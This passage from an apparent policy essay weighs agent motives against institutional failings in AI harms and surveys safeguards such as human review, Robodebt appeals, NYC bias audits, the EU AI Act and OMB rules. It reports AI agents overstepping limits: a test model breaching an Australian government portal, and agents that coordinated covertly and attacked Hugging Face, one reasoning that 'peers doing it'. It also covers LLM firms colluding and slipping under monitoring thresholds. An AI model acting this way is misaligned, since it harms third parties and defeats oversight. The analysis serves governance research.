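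An institutional analysis starts with OpenAI's decisions. In a statement reported in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company acknowledged that it was running a model without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The model could also reach real government websites. After this and other incidents, OpenAI blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. It also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation activity, which implies that some of it had not been monitored before.

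The delay continued on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours later. Its staff then spent several days confirming that the weakness existed. That is a sensible way to handle a stranger's tip about a weakness that somebody might exploit, but in this case OpenAI's own software had already exploited it. OpenAI explained this in the email, but sent it through a channel meant for ordinary tips.

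However, institutional failings don't explain why the agent broke in. Many companies are careless about what their software can reach, but most software stops when a website refuses it access. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to discover bad behaviour in low-stakes trials, but OpenAI was running such a trial and it caused the harm. Their argument works only if the trial is isolated from the outside world and somebody examines the results soon afterwards.

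The breach might not have happened if the agent had stopped when refused, even with access to the open internet. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the portal, whatever its motives. Only institutional changes could have shortened the delay. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and promised to inform affected parties immediately in future. Kwon also said OpenAI would support laws that made such reports compulsory.

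### What the two camps have said to each other

*AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and members of Kokotajlo's group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the speed of adoption, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. This is a good objection to the idea that every use of AI has to spread slowly, but it is less persuasive about the larger effects, since a hospital can take years to change even when its doctors already use chatbots.

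*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published jointly by the two sides in November 2025, lists points of agreement between them after their April essays. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. Much of their dispute was therefore about whether and when such systems would exist. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own AI research.

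A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the institutional position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but think human and organisational change will limit its pace. They chart views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. AI company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are in the same corner as some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules are in the opposite corner.

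Medicine shows how STABL's position differs. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could make clinical trials faster without making them less safe. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases may overlook the years that trials take, and someone who points out this delay may consider the argument finished.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, whereas the 2025 essay rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and treated looking further ahead as unnecessary. They plan repeated tests. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. These results are reasonable evidence about the agents they tested, but a few rejected papers can't show how long the gap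 will last. They now include alignment among the defences they want, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected.

### Different predictions and shared dangers

If AI capabilities stopped improving tomorrow, the danger would largely stop growing on the agent-motive model, because most of it comes from more capable systems. On the institutional view, harm could still increase for years as more landlords, agencies and employers adopted existing models. If capabilities instead rose very quickly while organisations barely changed, the danger would increase sharply on the agent-motive model, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slower effects.

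Researchers could also compare the influence of motive and institution directly. Suppose they train one agent to stop when refused access and leave another without that training. They run each agent 1,000 times in two simulated firms, a strict one that penalises unauthorised access and a lax one that rewards any correct answer. The trained agent breaks the rules 10 times in the strict firm and 20 times in the lax one, while the untrained agent breaks them 40 times in the strict firm and 300 times in the lax one. Compared with the trained agent in the strict firm, changing only the firm adds 10 violations and changing only the agent adds 30, but changing both adds 290. With results like these, it would make little sense to ask whether the motive or the institution was the real cause.

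Competition can produce the same combination outside the laboratory. Suppose a firm could spend three more months studying an agent before selling it. The delay would cost the firm $50 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 to 2 percent. The lower risk is worth $80 million to society, and the delay costs society less than $50 million if rivals pick up some of the sales. But if the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of any damage, the lower risk is worth just $20 million to it, so it sells the agent early. Nobody in the firm wants an accident, but if one happens, the cause may still be an agent pursuing an aim that three more months of study would have revealed.

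Agents can also put pressure on each other. Großmann quotes from an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents' behaviour apparently gave it a reason to go on, so testing it alone might have missed the problem. Großmann also cites a 2026 study in which organisations of several agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

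The two views conflict most over who should have powerful models. If agents' motives are the main danger, restricting the most capable systems to a few closely supervised laboratories could allow time to understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such drastic measures would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the most likely problems would then include inequality. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available anyway, so they want hospitals, banks and governments to prepare for agents that others have failed to control.

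## Which safeguards have institutions tried, and have they worked?

Governments have several kinds of rules meant to catch the mistakes of automated systems, and most look reasonable on paper. How much a rule protects people depends on what it requires and who can enforce it. Few of the rules have an enforcer able to check whether they are being followed, and researchers have measured the effects of very few.

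### A person who must approve

The most familiar safeguard is human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals and found three versions. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software. The strictest require "meaningful" review by someone who understands the system and also weighs other information.

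An agency can get around the first version by having someone click "approve". Green objects to the other two because people are bad at the task. London police who checked matches from a face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how the software reached its advice can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

Reviewers can also add errors. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those but wrongly overturns 45 (5 percent) of the 900 correct decisions. The review costs the agency money and raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 105.

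Green also argues that the promise of review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. Nobody had to show that judges could spot the score's mistakes. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision tends to be blamed, rather than the managers who chose the software.

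Green is probably too pessimistic about reviewers. In Dane County the judge did better than the tool would have done alone, and Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors. But his proposed remedy doesn't depend on how good reviewers are in general. An agency would have to publish evidence that its particular form of review works, and win public approval, before using a tool.

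### Robodebt and the right to appeal

Appeals should help people whom review has failed. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning that a government can lose appeals and carry on regardless.

From 2015 the Australian government used a computer program to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The program applied a fixed formula and did not use machine learning. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the program spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the program would calculate an income of A$800 for every fortnight. The benefits would look like overpayments even though every payment was correct. The government expected the person to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

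In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. All of them could have appealed, and some did. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging income alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't contest these rulings and the tribunal didn't publish them, so officials could cancel one person's debt and keep using income averaging on everyone else. The government gave in only in November 2019, after a test case had reached the Federal Court.

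In 2023, a royal commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language when they automate decisions, let outside experts examine the rules, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended an independent body with the power to audit automated systems. The government consulted on a general law in late 2024. It has also replaced the tribunal and revived a council that can investigate problems recurring across many cases, an ability the old system lacked.

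From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by federal privacy law will also have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decision their computer programs make or help to make. This applies to fixed formulas as well as learning systems. However, people who receive a decision letter can't learn from a general policy on a website whether software was behind it, or why the software reached its conclusion.

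### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main calculation is an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If the software selects 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But employers need not act when an audit finds bias, as New York City (2025) acknowledges.

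According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also leaves the auditor to decide whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the software alone can miss disparities that arise when people decide whether to follow it, as in Kentucky's courts. An employer can also leave out data from particular periods if it discloses that it did so.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by law. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Employers without these documents had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that replaces or "substantially assists" human decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether its software qualifies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

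The city's enforcers did not do much better. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that only three of 12 test calls to report a problem reached the right office.

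Relying on complaints was never likely to work, since applicants seldom know what software has screened them. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law has clearly failed to get many audits published. The compliance studies didn't test whether audits make hiring fairer.

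### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader. It treats AI as high-risk in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the system so that people can supervise it. Agencies and employers that use such a system have to assign competent people to supervise it. Under the Act, these supervisors should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on software, though Green's evidence suggests that awareness won't be enough. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

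None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the amendment described in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The delay was meant partly to give companies the technical standards they need before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

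Nobody will be able to measure the effect of these duties on decisions until about 2028. The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a European system like Robodebt.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies 365 days to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring and a way to appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small pilots that an agency's chief AI officer has certified. The same officer oversees the agency's compliance, so enforcement is largely internal.

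FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the April 3, 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every required field for its 90 high-impact uses, after retiring four others or moving them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped any uses that fell short. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments neither replied to FedScoop nor posted updates. They included Health and Human Services, the parent department of CMS, and Homeland Security, whose agents use a phone app to identify people from photographs.

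Agencies can waive a requirement if it would seriously impede critical operations, but they rarely do. The one waiver FedScoop describes let the Energy Department skip an independent review of a Los Alamos document-search tool that it hadn't classified as high-impact anyway.

An agency is less likely to need a waiver if it can remove a system's high-impact label. The Energy Department reclassified two high-impact uses at another laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. Agencies across the government reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 and labeled 12 percent of them high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. That is about one for every four uses that kept the label.

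The usual justification was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called this test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the rules, would prefer to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. OMB says a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but the wording still lets an agency argue that its official, not the software, made the decision. Green found a similar loophole in older laws.

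The deadline made some agencies withdraw systems, which is more than New York's law has visibly achieved. The remaining safeguards are harder to assess because the only evidence is what agencies report about themselves. For any given safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had stated nothing in the register *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Even a completed entry shows only that an agency reports having an appeal process, not how many people have used it or won.

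### Fines for colluding agents

These rules were all written for single systems, but AI agents increasingly work in groups. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate although they were meant to work alone. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

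In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) share Großmann's concern that well-behaved agents can do harm together. They want published rules for groups of agents, with monitoring and penalties while the agents work. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on collusion in a companion paper with the same main title.

In one simulation, two language models each ran a firm. Both firms could make the same two products, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. The firms chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The researchers looked for market division, in which each firm leaves one product to the other. They graded every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how much more the firms specialised than would be expected under competition.

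Some firms had no rule against collusion, some had a written ban in their instructions, and the rest faced a published scale of penalties. Software checked the firms' output for signs of collusion. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. A firm that changed its behaviour could return to good standing.

| | No rule | Written ban | Penalties |
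|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The penalties worked for all six pairings of three models, while the written ban was unreliable. With the ban, the average grade fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

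The penalties rest on a simple condition. Colluding doesn't pay if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of getting caught, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the market that the researchers copied from an earlier study, the price of each product is 100 minus half the total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50. Under competition the price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price of 70, it earns 1,800, so Δπ is 356. With an even chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be at least 712. The first fine, 35 percent of 1,800, is only 630. The second is 1,350, which is enough.

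The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Fear of penalties therefore did not keep most firms honest from the start, and many apparently changed only after paying a fine.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The monitoring software looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to grade the runs, so firms that learned to avoid fines would get better grades almost automatically. The firms facing penalties also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices.

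The most serious problem is that dividing a market doesn't always raise prices. In the earlier study, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Total output of each product is then 85, which gives a price of 57.5, below the 63 expected under competition. Fining firms for this pattern could therefore make customers worse off.

### From the simulation to a real regulator

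Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' software had access to all of each firm's output, and no firm could hide its records, hire lawyers or lobby for a weaker rule. A real enforcer's chance of catching a violation is usually much lower. If New York's employers expected the city to catch one violation in 17, as it did among the companies it checked, deterring them would take a penalty of at least 17 times what an employer saves by breaking the law. Local Law 144 caps fines at $1,500 per violation.

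Simulations are therefore more useful for finding bad rules than for confirming good ones. If agents find a loophole when the enforcer can see everything, they will probably find it in a real market too. A rule that works in a simulation mostly shows that it could work in practice if someone paid for the monitoring. Results may also depend on the market and the model, since GPT-5-mini did respond to a request not to collude in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments.

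A monitor can apply fixed thresholds or use a language model to judge each case. Fixed thresholds are predictable and take few resources to run, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could learn to stay just below them. A language model could be more flexible, but Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that it may share the faults of the models it monitors.

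In November 2026 Törnberg proposed seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, drawing on research into how people manage shared resources and how scientists correct each other. The main example is a scientific journal in which agents write and review the papers.

| Principle | In a journal for AI agents | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute in return for benefits | Agents' operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews written to earn credits |
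| Accountable authority | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Established editors reward those who agree with them |
| Separate functions | One decision on whether a finding is sound, another on how much attention it deserves | Poor coordination between the two |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different models | Different agents make the same mistake because they share training data |
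| Criticism and correction | Credit for repeating experiments and finding errors | A flood of pointless challenges |
| Human direction | People set the research goals and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
| Adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work separately clash when combined |

Törnberg presents these as hypotheses, since agents can be copied or replaced and may not care about their reputations as people do. To test the hypotheses, Törnberg proposes giving identical groups of agents the same work under different rules, which is nearly impossible with human societies. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal that follows several of the principles, but reports no results from it yet.

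### Preparing for failure

A resilient institution can withstand errors and misuse, however the model behaves. For example, a benefits agency could keep paying people while they dispute a decision, and keep enough trained staff to process payments by hand if it has to switch the software off. The agency wouldn't need to predict how the software will fail, so both measures would help with a faulty formula as well as a faulty model.

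Resilience also helps against AI agents that other people control. A bank can't retrain a criminal's agent, but it can hold a large transfer to a new account for a day. Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience but don't want to preserve institutions unchanged. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Institutions may be too slow, however. Robodebt ran for four years before the government conceded, and the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. Slow correction is more harmful when software makes decisions faster. If a system wrongly refuses 10 claims a day, 900 will have been wrongly refused by the time of a review after 90 days, or 90,000 if automation raises the rate to 1,000 a day.

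One partial safeguard is to slow the software down instead of trying to keep up with it. An agency could automatically suspend refusals after the first 50 in a day until an official has looked at a sample. It could also give two weeks' notice before cutting benefits. Such limits work however fast the model is, but they cause delays, which can also do harm, as patients waiting for injections under WISeR found.

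Such limits don't stop outsiders. An attacker's agent won't wait two weeks, or even until the next daily inbox check like the one at Services Australia. The objection about speed is much stronger for attacks, because an institution needs automated defences and staff who can respond within hours.

Resilience is also hard to enforce, because few laws specify how much is enough. Banking is a partial exception. Since January 2025, the EU has required financial firms to test whether they can keep working when their computer systems fail. Other institutions could run similar drills. An agency could switch its model off for a day without warning the staff, or plant 100 known errors among its decisions and record how many the staff find and how quickly.
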